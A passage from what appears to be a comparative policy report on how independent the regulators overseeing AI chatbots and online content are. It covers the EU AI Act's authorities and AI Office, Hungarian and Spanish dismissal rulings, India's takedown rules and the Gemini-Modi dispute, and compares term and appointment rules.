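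The FTC could avoid most of this by asking developers to publish their system prompts. Users, journalists and rival companies could then read the instruction about housing in the developer's own words, and the developer would not have to call it ideological. Users would depend less on two commissioners' opinion of what counts as bias. The three digital rights groups think a duty to publish might survive a free speech challenge because the text already exists, and they cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some such disclosure. Published prompts would not reveal a slant that came from training, and researchers disagree about how reliably models follow their prompts. But they would expose the easiest and fastest way of changing what a chatbot tells voters. Trump's purchasing order already accepts the same disclosure from companies that sell to the government.

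## The European Union: independence duties for AI authorities

European governments have less control over many of their regulators than American presidents, who can now dismiss the commissioners who regulate chatbots. EU law bars ministers from instructing data protection and media authorities, and the EU Court of Justice has ruled against governments that cut regulators' terms short. The rules for AI authorities are weaker, and they put the European Commission, the EU's political executive, in charge of the best-known chatbots.

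### Five laws on independence

The European Union (2016) set its strictest independence standard in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on personal data. Members of a data protection authority must act with "complete independence" and may not seek or take instructions from anyone. They serve for at least four years, and a state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The authority has its own staff, who answer only to its members, and a separate public budget.

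Even the GDPR lets a national parliament, government, head of state or independent body appoint a data protection authority's members, as long as the procedure is transparent. According to the introductory text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, courts can still review an authority's decisions and auditors can check its spending.

EU law began protecting the independence of media regulators later. Until 2018 a member state could in principle have had no media regulator, according to the Council of Europe's *The independence of media*. The revised Audiovisual Media Services Directive now requires each state to have a regulator that is legally distinct from the government and takes no instructions when it applies the directive. National law must set the conditions for appointing and dismissing the regulator's head, according to AVIA (2024), a video industry association, and a government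 that dismisses a head must justify this publicly. The *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) gives these regulators more tasks and holds them to the directive's standard. It also created a European board of regulators, which the Council of Europe describes as independent, to advise the Commission.

The Digital Services Act again uses the phrase "complete independence" and forbids instructions from any public authority or private party (text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*). But it sets no minimum term of office or grounds for dismissal, and the University of Liège (2024) finds no specific rules on who may sit on the authority.

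The AI Act requires much less. Under the current text of *Article 70*, published by the European Commission, national authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must avoid conduct incompatible with their duties. States must give the authorities enough money and expert staff, and report on this to the Commission every two years.

| Law | Instructions | Dismissal | Resources |
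|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Banned | Only for serious misconduct or unfitness; terms of at least four years | Own staff and separate public budget |
| Audiovisual directive and Media Freedom Act | Banned | Only under conditions set in advance, with public reasons | Adequate staff and own public budget |
| Digital Services Act | Banned | No rule in the articles | Adequate staff and freedom to manage its budget |
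| AI Act, Article 70 | No explicit ban | No rule | Adequate staff and money, but no separate budget |

A court could interpret "independently" as banning instructions, since an authority that drops a case on a minister's orders is hardly independent. But that reading is harder to defend because EU legislators wrote an explicit ban into the three older standards and left it out here.

The weaker wording comes from product safety law, on which the AI Act draws heavily. Inspectors of toys and machines often work inside ministries, and their decisions don't win votes for any party. This reasoning suits AI in lifts and medical devices but applies poorly to political deepfakes. The Act does require the authorities that supervise high-risk AI in policing, border control, courts and elections to meet the independence standards of data protection law, which is why Germany created a separate chamber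 for these uses inside its Federal Network Agency. That requirement does not cover ordinary labelling duties.

### The commissioner whose office disappeared

In September 2008 András Jóri began a six-year term as Hungary's data protection commissioner. A new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012, and its transitional rules ended his term almost three years early. A new authority took over his files, and the president appointed Attila Péterfalvi to lead it for nine years, on the prime minister's proposal.

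The Commission sued Hungary and won at the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Commission v Hungary* (2014). Hungary had argued that independence concerned how an authority worked, not who ran it. It said that if nobody instructed the new body, replacing the head was a national matter, especially as the constitution required the change. Hungary also argued that Jóri disagreed with the new model and did not want to lead it.

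The Court held that a ban on instructions is necessary but not enough. A regulator who knows that the government can end their term early may do what the government wants without being told to. The Court calls this "prior compliance", and the mere risk of it breaches the duty of complete independence.

The Court also held that the reorganisation did not excuse the dismissal. A country may redesign its authority, but it must let the incumbent finish the term unless there are "overriding and objectively verifiable" reasons against it. Jóri's office and its successor did essentially the same work, and Hungary could have written transitional rules to keep him. Hungary could not use its own constitution as a defence against EU law.

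The Court had set precedents in two earlier cases. In 2010 it ruled against Germany because state bodies could scrutinise the decisions of data protection authorities. Peers (2014), a law professor, explains that it ruled against Austria in 2012 because the country's authority was formally part of the civil service and so might appear partial.

Hungary's best argument was that if the fear of losing a post can influence a regulator, so can the hope of a second term, which EU law allows. That argument went unanswered. A single, longer term would remove this influence, but the GDPR lets each country decide whether to allow reappointment.

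The ruling also came too late to help Jóri. His term would have ended less than six months later, and Péterfalvi kept the post. The judges declared that Hungary had broken the law but did not prescribe a remedy, because such proceedings do not cover remedies. A government willing to lose in court could therefore still replace a regulator with one it preferred.

In 2016 the Court ruled on a similar reform in Spain, which had merged its telecoms regulator into a larger competition authority in 2013 and dismissed the regulator's president and a board member before their terms ended. EU telecoms law allowed dismissal only on conditions set in advance, though it did not use the phrase "complete independence". The Court held that a merger alone could not justify the dismissals unless rules guaranteed that the members' independence would not be endangered. The introduction to the Digital Services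 Act repeats this principle almost word for word.

The audiovisual directive's dismissal rule resembles the one in the Spanish case, so the ruling makes Hungary's removal of its Media Council in 2026 harder to defend. Neither judgment settles whether a regulator's earlier capture by a political party counts as an overriding reason.

The case law gives AI authorities less protection. In both cases the regulators had terms protected by law, and the Court enforced that protection. Article 70 does not require a fixed term. If a national law lets a minister replace the head of the AI authority at any time, a dismissed head would have no protected term and would have to rely on the word "independently".

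### Government agencies as supervisors

Many governments were slow to choose AI authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). Since then Poland has set up a new commission and Germany has chosen an existing regulator.

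Italy's AI law of September 2025 gave oversight roles to two government agencies. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) handles inspections and penalties, and the Agency for Digital Italy approves the bodies that test high-risk systems. The prime minister appoints the ACN's director after a cabinet discussion and can dismiss the director in the same way.

There are good practical reasons for choosing the ACN, which already inspects computer systems and employs technical experts, who are scarce. But Italy also had an independent regulator with experience of AI, its data protection authority, which temporarily stopped ChatGPT from operating in the country in 2023. Parliament elects the authority's four members, and a prime minister can't remove them. Lack of expertise was therefore a weaker excuse in Italy than it might be in a small country that has to build an AI regulator from nothing.

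Spain created a specialised agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act was final. The agency belongs to the digital ministry, whose state secretary for digitalisation and AI presides over it. The same official therefore promotes the government's AI policy and heads the body that supervises AI companies.

Spain's draft AI law of March 2025 handled the sensitive cases better. The Central Electoral Board, which consists of eight Supreme Court judges drawn by lot and five professors proposed by the political parties, would supervise AI in elections. The judiciary's governing council would supervise AI in the courts, and AESIA would supervise most other systems. This division makes sense because a ministry's agency is a poor judge of election technology, and the same reasoning applies to an unlabelled campaign video.

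The Italian and Spanish arrangements show a weakness in design but do not show misuse. Both countries can point out that Article 70 allows several kinds of authority. They could still protect the people in charge, without creating a new agency, by giving them fixed terms, limiting the grounds for dismissal and requiring ministers to publish any instruction.

### Who enforces the labels

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide AI systems must tell people when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Companies whose systems were already on the market in August had until 2 December to add the marks.

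Organisations and professionals that use AI have separate duties. They must visibly label deepfakes, even if the provider has already added a hidden mark. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters such as politics or health, unless a person has checked its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People who post deepfakes for private, non-professional reasons are exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

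National authorities enforce most of this, and the Commission calls the role of its AI Office "limited". The Office supervises few companies, but they are important ones. Under the amended rules in the European Commission's *Article 75*, it alone supervises AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, with some exceptions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on their developers' own models. The Office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

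The office's exclusive power covers only the developer and its sister companies. Suppose an Italian opposition party uses an American company's video generator to make a deepfake of the prime minister and publishes it without a label. If the generator failed to add a hidden mark, the AI Office in Brussels would pursue the American company. The party would normally answer to the ACN for the missing label, and the prime minister can dismiss the ACN's director.

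The labelling duty mostly regulates conduct, but its exceptions call for judgment. An evidently satirical video needs only a disclosure that does not spoil the work, so the authority must decide which videos are evidently satirical. A news site can leave the label off an AI-written article if its review went beyond spelling and formalities, so an inspector may ask how the editors reviewed it. An authority loyal to the government could accept a friendly site's word and demand records from a critical one.

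The Commission's guidelines reduce this discretion with criteria and examples. A voluntary code of practice also describes how companies can comply, and those that don't sign it may face more requests for information. An authority could still enforce the rules selectively, because a guideline on what counts as satire can't make it open a case against its own government. A public register of complaints and their outcomes would let outsiders see whether the authority treats parties alike.

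### The Commission as regulator

The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the AI Act defines "AI Office" to mean the Commission itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. Article 64, on the office, provides for adequate resources but contains no independence rule, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The independence duty in Article 70 binds national authorities.

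The amendments of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, made the office much more powerful. It can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office can also impose fines and accept binding commitments from companies. During the negotiations, the member states added some limits. Agence Europe reported that a company need not answer a "simple request" for information, but risks a fine if it answers with distorted data.

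The official reasons appear in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission already had exclusive control over the rules for general-purpose models, and supervising a model together with the chatbot built on it should be more coherent. Very large platforms can also cause harm across many countries. The member states' slow start strengthened the practical case.

The case against the arrangement is that the Commission's other jobs could influence its enforcement. It also proposes EU laws, promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade deals. A fine on an American developer could become a bargaining chip in tariff talks, and a European developer might expect gentler treatment. The commissioners who make the final decisions are politicians nominated by national governments. Under the EU treaty, a commissioner must resign if the Commission's president asks, so none of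 them has the job security that the Court demanded for Jóri.

An episode in August 2024 shows how informal pressure can arise. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for digital rules, published a letter warning Elon Musk about harmful content on X shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump there during the American election campaign. The Commission said that its president had not agreed to the letter's timing or wording. Breton had reason to remind a large platform of its legal duties, but the timing linked a regulator's warning to one candidate's interview.

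Parts of the office's mandate are also vague. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which, as Marcelin notes, can include negative effects on democratic processes. This duty is close to a rule about conduct when it covers attempts to mislead voters about polling dates, but it would require particular viewpoints if it covered a chatbot's answers on migration or EU membership. The Commission has an interest in what voters think of the EU.

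The new division of work also creates a gap for election-related AI. Article 75 leaves AI for the administration of justice with national authorities but makes no such exception for high-risk systems designed to influence voters. If one company builds both the model and such a system, supervision moves from a national authority that must meet data protection standards to the Commission, which has no equivalent duty in the AI Act. The detailed requirements for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, so legislators still have time to extend the exception to elections.

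The Commission's defenders have a strong case that it is harder for one national government to capture than a national regulator. The treaty requires the Commission to be completely independent and forbids commissioners from taking instructions from any government. The 27 commissioners, one from each member state, come from several political families and decide collectively. Under Orbán, a Hungarian opposition party would have had good reason to prefer an enforcer in Brussels to one in Budapest. The European Parliament can also force the whole Commission to resign with a two-thirds vote. These protections work less well against a political majority at EU level, and a captured AI Office would affect all 27 countries.

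Courts are the main check on the office, and companies can challenge its decisions at the EU Court of Justice. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the investigation is necessary or demand the case file. The office must notify the national authority before it bans or withdraws a system from that country's market.

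Other checks only produce advice or explanations. Member states' representatives sit on an AI board that advises the Commission, and the Commission selects the scientific panel that supports the office. When a national authority asks the office to investigate a company, the office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines, but Article 75 does not require it to publish those reasons. Publication matters because favouritism often means doing nothing, and a company that escapes an investigation won't go to court about it.

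The European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors the EU's institutions, is an existing model for a more independent EU supervisor. Parliament and the member states jointly appoint the supervisor from a list drawn up after a public call for candidates, and only the Court of Justice can dismiss the supervisor. A similar body for AI would be harder to create because the Court limits how much discretion the Commission can hand to a separate agency.

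A smaller reform would leave the final decision with the commissioners but forbid them from instructing the office's staff during an investigation. The office would publish the staff's recommendation alongside the decision, including any decision not to act. Commissioners could still overrule the staff for political reasons, but the public would see that they had overruled them.

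## India: ministries as judges of online content

In India, ministries rather than an independent regulator decide which online content is unlawful. By contrast, the EU treaty forbids members of the European Commission, which is also a political body, to take instructions from governments. India's Supreme Court told the government in 1995 to set up an independent authority for the airwaves. No government has created one for private broadcasters, and ministries took charge of regulating the internet as well.

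The ministries' main lever is a legal immunity for online companies. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000 protects "intermediaries", companies that carry other people's content, from liability for what their users post. To keep this protection, known as safe harbour, companies must follow rules written by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). A company that breaks them can face lawsuits and prosecutions over its users' posts, so the ministry can pressure companies to comply without fining them.

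### The fact-check unit

On 6 April 2023 MeitY added a rule under which a fact-check unit chosen by the government would identify "fake or false or misleading" claims about the central government's business. Platforms had to make reasonable efforts not to carry those claims or risk losing safe harbour. Kunal Kamra, a stand-up comedian who often mocks the government, challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. Groups representing journalists and publishers also challenged it.

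Their central objection was that the government would be judging claims about itself. Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024) points out that the unit would work under the central government and probably consist entirely of its appointees. If a newspaper reported that officials had undercounted deaths in an epidemic, those officials could have the report declared false. The word "misleading" made this worse, because it can cover an accurate figure that a critic uses to make a minister look bad.

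The government replied that it knows the facts of its own business best and that citizens have a right to accurate information. It said that the rule covered facts, not opinion or satire. A platform could also keep a flagged post online with a warning and defend it in court.

Forged circulars about exams or welfare payments do real harm, and a ministry can quickly check whether it issued one. But it doesn't need power over the post, because it can publish a denial, as the government's Press Information Bureau had been doing through a fact-checking service since 2019. The option of going to court also offered little protection, since a platform gains almost nothing from defending one user's post and could lose its immunity by doing so.

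The two judges who heard the case split on 31 January 2024. Justice G.S. Patel voted to strike the rule down, while Justice Neela Gokhale voted to uphold it, reasoning that officials are not biased merely because the government appointed them. A third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, sided with Patel on 20 September. He found the key terms vague and the rule broader than the act it was made under, according to BOOM's *Bombay HC Strikes Down Centres Plan For Fact-Check Unit* (2024). He also held that citizens have no right to receive only "true" information, and that the state has no duty to guarantee it. The formal judgment, Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024), followed six days later.

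The case took almost 18 months, but the unit did no damage in that time, mainly because the government's lawyers had promised not to set it up while the judges deliberated. The Supreme Court of India (2024) noted that they extended the promise 11 times. After the judges split, Chandurkar declined to make the government wait for his ruling. On 20 March 2024, a month before voting began in a general election, the government named the Press Information Bureau's service as the official unit. The Supreme Court suspended that decision the next day.

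### A chatbot's answer about Modi

A dispute over AI began in February 2024, while the fact-check case was waiting for its third judge. A user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen. It was more hesitant when asked the same about Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, so critics had some reason to complain of inconsistency.

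A journalist flagged the answer on X to Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister. Within 12 hours, Chandrasekhar publicly accused Google of breaking the IT rules and several provisions of criminal law but did not explain how, The Wire reported.

On 1 March MeitY sent companies an advisory telling them to obtain the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, according to the Internet Governance Project (2024), an academic research group. Companies also had to label such models as fallible, warn users through a pop-up and embed traceable data in AI-generated content. The advisory also told them not to let their systems permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. It defined few of its terms. The minister then said it did not apply to start-ups, although the text contained no such exception. IAPP, an association of privacy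 professionals, describes the confusion over whom it covered.

After protests from the industry, MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the need for permission but kept the instruction on bias, according to a note by the law firm AZB & Partners, *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). India had come within two weeks of the kind of licensing that China applies to AI models, and the ministry backed down without any court being involved.

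The first advisory may still have had an effect. That month, Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about the Indian election. It had announced such limits in December 2023, so the dispute may not have been the reason. Outsiders cannot easily find out because officials have refused requests for records of their contacts with AI companies.

Platforms could contest the ministry's advisories or delay complying, because no rule tied compliance to safe harbour. In March 2026 the ministry proposed a new rule 3(4), under which intermediaries would have to comply with its clarifications, advisories, directions and guidelines to keep their immunity (MeitY, *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders*, 2026). In August an official said that MeitY might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the package (Hindustan Times, *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter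 compliances*, 2026). If it took effect, an instruction like the one on bias would bind companies without a new law, and a minister angry about a chatbot's answer could send a legally enforceable letter. The effect on chatbots is uncertain for now because, as the government told Parliament in July, whether an AI service counts as an intermediary depends on what it does (ANI, *AI Safe Harbour Rules*, 2026).

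### The rules on AI-generated content

MeitY's rules on AI-generated content took effect on 20 February 2026. They apply to "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video that a computer has created or altered so that it looks authentic and viewers are likely to take it for a real person or event. The law firm Khaitan & Co explains that the definition excludes text alone and good-faith editing. The labelling rules therefore do not cover a chatbot's written answer about a politician.

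Services that let people make such material must label it and embed data that identifies its origin. Before publishing a post, large social networks must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label it prominently if it is. These conduct rules require more of platforms than the EU's Article 50 does, because networks in India must check their users' declarations.

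The rules also cut the time allowed for removing content of every kind, including ordinary text, according to the legal news site Bar & Bench (2026) and Vikaspedia's government guide, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*.

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | Deadline since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or an official's removal notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
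| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A complaint asking for removal of certain other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

A fake nude image can reach thousands of people in an afternoon, so a two-hour limit for removing one is defensible. The three-hour limit is harder to defend because it applies to notices based on grounds such as public order, defamation and morality. No company can properly assess whether an article is defamatory in three hours, so most will delete it before assessing it.

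### Who can order a removal

Storyboard18 reported that junior police officers, including sub-inspectors, could send removal notices until November 2025. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) require a notice to come from an official of at least joint secretary rank or, in the police, a deputy inspector general. The notice must state the law the content breaks and give the content's exact address. Each month, a more senior official in the same government, a secretary, reviews whether the notices were necessary and proportionate.

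The government said these changes would prevent arbitrary restrictions (Press Information Bureau's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025)). They are an improvement, because a written reason gives a court something to examine and a senior officer has more to lose from a bad order. But everyone involved works for the government, and with a three-hour deadline, the monthly review may come weeks after the post has disappeared.

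Many officials can now send notices. In May 2026 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) authorised its joint secretary for films to do so. In June the Delhi Home Department (2026) published a list of those authorised, which includes its top official and senior officers from across the city's police.

The rules provide no appeal against an official's notice. A user can complain to the platform and then go to a Grievance Appellate Committee, which reviews the platform's decision. The central government appoints the committee's members. The notice goes to the platform, and the rules do not require anyone to give the author a hearing. An author who wants to challenge the government has to petition a High Court, and may first have to find out who asked for the removal.

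### The Sahyog cases

Officials send many of these notices through Sahyog, an online portal that the home ministry launched in October 2024. X sued in the Karnataka High Court in March 2025, arguing that section 79 only sets out when a company loses its immunity and gives officials no power to order removals. In X's view, that power comes from section 69A of the same act, under which a committee examines each request, normally with an opportunity for a hearing. The Supreme Court upheld section 69A in 2015 partly because of those safeguards. If officials can obtain the same result through section 79, they have little reason to use the slower procedure.

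Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the case on 24 September 2025. According to Business Standard (2025), he called the portal "a beacon of cooperation" against cybercrime and said that social media could not be left in "anarchic freedom". The digital rights group SFLC.in explains that the judgment also held that X, as a foreign company, cannot rely on the free speech guarantee in Article 19 of the constitution, which protects only citizens. American broadcasters such as ABC can go to court over their own speech, but in India the platforms with the money to sue may lack that right, leaving challenges to users who often cannot afford them.

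X appealed. The judge had suggested that it meant to defy Indian law, and X responded that it had received 29,118 government removal requests between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641, or 91%, of them (LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*). So even a company willing to sue the government usually does what officials ask, though the figures don't show how many requests concerned politics, and many probably dealt with fraud or abuse.

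DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers, also appealed, and Kamra and the senior lawyer Haresh Jagtiani challenged the portal in Bombay. Indian citizens can make the free speech argument that the Karnataka court denied to X. But on 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court suspended all four cases at the government's request, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The government wants the Supreme Court to take over the cases and settle the meaning of section 79. A single national answer is sensible, since two High Courts might disagree, but the order left the portal running while the lawsuits were stopped. In September the Bombay court adjourned Kamra's petition indefinitely, according to *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (Benwal, 2026).

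Judges have encouraged wider use of Sahyog. The Gujarat High Court, in a case about deepfakes, directed X to join the portal, and in August X asked it to change the order (LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026)). In October the Supreme Court, discussing child abuse material, said that it expected much more of Sahyog than the portal could yet do, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). The same portal carries notices about public order and defamation, so better tools for removing child abuse material could also make it easier to remove the content those notices target.

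### Courts in place of a regulator

Indian courts did stop the government from ruling on whether content about itself was true, and the Supreme Court acted within a day when it mattered most. But the fact-check rule was easy to strike down before anyone had used it, because it was a single published text and the government had agreed to wait. Removal notices, by contrast, arrive by the thousand, mostly out of public view, and each takes effect in three hours. More than a year and a half after X first sued, the courts have not finally decided whether officials may issue these notices under section 79.

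Even if X won in court, most of this would stay in place. Officials would have to use section 69A, which has more safeguards, but its committees still consist of government officials. A court that rules on whether a power is lawful still cannot check thousands of notices a month.

Defenders of the current system can say that an elected government answers to voters and that deepfakes spread too fast for tribunals. Speed matters most for sexual images, fraud and child abuse, where officials seldom have to judge anyone's politics, so Parliament could keep the short deadlines for those. For posts about governments, parties and politicians, it could require officials to persuade a panel whose members the government could not dismiss. The panel would hear from the author and rule within two days, and officials could still publish a correction in the meantime.

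## Appointment, removal and funding rules compared

An independent panel on removal notices in India would still need someone to choose its members, pay them and decide when they leave. The eight jurisdictions described so far handle these matters very differently.

| Body | Who appoints | Term | Removal | Money | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary: Media Council, 2010–26 | Parliament by two thirds; prime minister's choice as chair | 9 years, not staggered | Listed grounds | Spectrum charges and industry fees | One party chose every member for 16 years |
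| Poland: KRRiT | Sejm two, Senate one, president two | 6 years, not staggered | Listed grounds or a rejected annual report | State budget | Whole council changed three times, 2005–16 |
| Poland: AI commission (chair) | Sejm by simple majority, with the Senate's consent | 5 years | Closed list | Digital ministry's part of the state budget | Began work in autumn 2026 |
| South Korea: KCC, until 2025 | President two, president's party one, opposition two | 3 years, not staggered | Listed grounds or impeachment | State budget | Shrank to two members; parliament then abolished it |
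| UK: Ofcom (chair) | One minister | 4 years | Listed grounds, including unfitness | Industry fees | Ruled against programmes by governing-party MPs |
| Germany: media authorities | Mostly social groups, sometimes parliaments | Varies | Varies | Share of the household broadcasting fee | No government takeover; some political choices of director |
| Germany: Bundesnetzagentur (president) | Federal government, after a proposal by a council of politicians | 5 years | Important reason | Federal budget | Coalition politicians backed a Green for a second term |
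| US: FCC | President, with a Senate majority | 5 years, staggered | No stated limit | Industry fees | Demanded early renewals a day after the president attacked ABC |
| US: FTC | President, with a Senate majority | 7 years, staggered | For cause until 2026, now at will | Congress, partly from merger fees | Proposed the chatbot policy that the president ordered |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | None | No special protection | EU budget | New powers in 2026, little record |
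| India: ministries | Government | None | At will | State budget | Officials order removals directly |

Among these regulators, appointment rules are a poor guide to independence. A single minister picks Ofcom's chair, yet Ofcom has ruled against the governing party's MPs. Hungary's council served one party even though its members had long terms and were appointed by a two-thirds vote. But counting good and bad results would prove little, because the group is small and several of the regulators are well known because something went wrong. It is more useful to examine how each rule works when a party tries to get around it.

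### How many seats a government can fill

The effect of staggered terms is the easiest to calculate of any safeguard. If terms last L years and end at even intervals, a government in office for T years fills about T/L of the seats. On a board with nine seats and nine-year terms, one seat opens each year, so a government has chosen four members after four years and needs a fifth year for a majority. With six-year terms, it has chosen six of the nine after four years.

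| Board | Seats filled in 4 years | Seats filled in 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nine seats, nine-year terms | 4 | 8 |
| Nine seats, six-year terms | 6 | 9 |
| Five seats, seven-year terms (FTC) | About 3 | 5 |
| Five seats, five-year terms (FCC) | 4 | 5 |

In the two American cases, no more than three members may come from one party, but three seats are already a majority.

Staggered terms keep a government from choosing a majority of a regulator's members only if the terms last more than twice as long as the government does. Nine-year terms are enough against a government that lasts four years. Orbán governed for 16, so terms in Hungary would have had to last more than 32 years. Staggering therefore works only if voters change their government fairly often.

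Poland's draft reform would stagger appointments over six years and split them among the Sejm (four seats), the Senate (two) and the president (three). A party that held both chambers and the presidency for four years would choose six of the nine members. Without the presidency, it would choose about two thirds of the chambers' six seats, or four, a minority. With only one of the two safeguards, a party that held just the chambers would choose a majority within four years.

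The calculation assumes that members serve their full terms. If a chair resigns early, a friendly government can pick the successor and start a new term, as Fidesz did in 2021. At the FCC and FTC, a replacement serves only the rest of the old term, which removes most of the advantage of resigning early.

However long the commissioners' terms are, a president who can dismiss them at will can remove the whole board in the first week in office. A law that ends every term early has the same effect. New majorities passed such laws in Poland in 2005, South Korea in 2025 and Hungary in 2026.

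### When one party has two thirds

A two-thirds vote is meant to force parties to agree on candidates. But in 2010 Fidesz and its ally held 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's parliament, or 68%, and needed no other party's votes. In 2014 they won about 45% of the vote and 133 of 199 seats, the minimum for two thirds. According to CMPF's *Hungary 2026* (2026), a country report by a media research centre at the European University Institute in Florence, they won two thirds of the seats at all four elections from 2010 to 2022, and Tisza won two thirds in April 2026.

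No Hungarian election since 2010 has produced a parliament in which the two-thirds rule required a deal between government and opposition, largely because the electoral system gives the winner a much larger share of seats than of votes. The rule is much safer in the German Länder, where seats are roughly proportional to votes. The danger there is that a party with just over a third of the seats can block everyone else's candidates.

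Raising the threshold to three quarters would have stopped Fidesz in 2010, but it would also have let any group with just over a quarter of the seats block appointments. Proportional election avoids both problems. If MPs rank candidates and fill all the seats in one ballot by single transferable vote, any group larger than 1/(k+1) of parliament is guaranteed one of k seats. Just over an eighth of parliament therefore guarantees one of seven. The opposition held 32% of the seats in 2010, so it would have won two of the seven by voting together. Tisza has refused Fidesz's candidates under the 2026 law, but under proportional election the majority could not have refused the opposition's, and the opposition could not have kept the other five seats empty.

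Two members out of seven cannot block a decision, but they can read the files, publish dissents and warn the public, which no opposition nominee could do in the old Hungarian council.

### Empty seats

A board cannot meet once vacancies leave it with fewer members than its quorum. South Korea's new commission would reach that point with four vacancies, which only a parliamentary majority hostile to the president could cause. Poland's KRRiT needs four votes out of five, so two vacancies are enough to stop it from making decisions. The Sejm and the president each appoint two members, so either could cause this by failing to appoint anyone.

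Korea's old commission had the reverse problem, because it needed only a majority of the members in office to act. The FTC's rule is similar, which is why two commissioners could approve the chatbot proposal with three seats empty. The FCC needs three members for a quorum and had exactly three when ABC sued, so in principle its only Democrat could have held up commission votes by staying away. But that would not have stopped the order to ABC, because a staff bureau issued it.

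No quorum can solve this by itself, so the law also needs a limit on vacancies, such as the automatic appointment suggested above for South Korea. *Mapping report on the independence of media national regulatory authorities (NRAs)* (Lacourt, 2026) shows that the strength of such limits varies across the 32 European countries it covers. If members boycott meetings, the law could allow a second meeting, called with proper notice, to decide with fewer members present.

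### Scoring the law

Gilardi scored the legal independence of 106 regulators from 0 to 1. The regulators came from 17 West European countries and seven sectors, including telecoms, financial markets and food safety. Officials answered questionnaires about what their statutes said. The score gave equal weight to five groups of rules, covering the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its money and organisation, and its powers. The highest score was 0.83. About a fifth of the regulators scored 0 because a ministry did the job itself, as ministries do in India.

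Regulators of telecoms and electricity scored about twice as high as those for medicines, food and the environment. Gilardi also found stronger protection in countries where power often passed between governments with different aims. Protection was weaker where many "veto players", such as coalition partners or a second chamber, could block a change of policy. Governments in those countries had less need for an independent agency to make their promises last.

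Three of the items in Gilardi's index can be applied to regulators in the cases above.

| Regulator | Term | Who appoints | Dismissal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's Media Council, 2010–26 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| FTC before *Slaughter* | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| FTC after *Slaughter* | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Ofcom's chair | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Hungary's council scores twice as high as Ofcom's chair, partly because the scale gives credit for election by parliament even if one party can carry the vote alone. The FTC still scores 0.52 after *Slaughter*, although its commissioners' seven-year terms no longer protect them from removal by the president. The full index has many more items, but it also averages them, which assumes that a strong rule can make up for a weak one.

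Jamison makes a similar assumption, describing independence as a bundle of features and urging lawmakers to strengthen some when others weaken. This works for features such as a precise statute or a duty to publish, which still restrain a commission whose members the president can dismiss. It doesn't work for long terms, because their effect depends entirely on the dismissal rule.

Researchers also disagree about how to rank appointment methods. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop used data on 175 agencies worldwide to test which legal protections tend to occur together. They dropped the questions about who appoints the head and the board, because the answers either had no relation to the other protections or did not fall into a sensible order. This gives little support to the common belief that appointment by parliament is always safer than appointment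 by ministers.

### Comparing law with practice

Independence in practice is harder to measure. Hanretty and Koop collected the dates in office of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in Western Europe. They looked for short tenures and for changes of chief executive within six months of a new government, both of which they treated as signs of political control.

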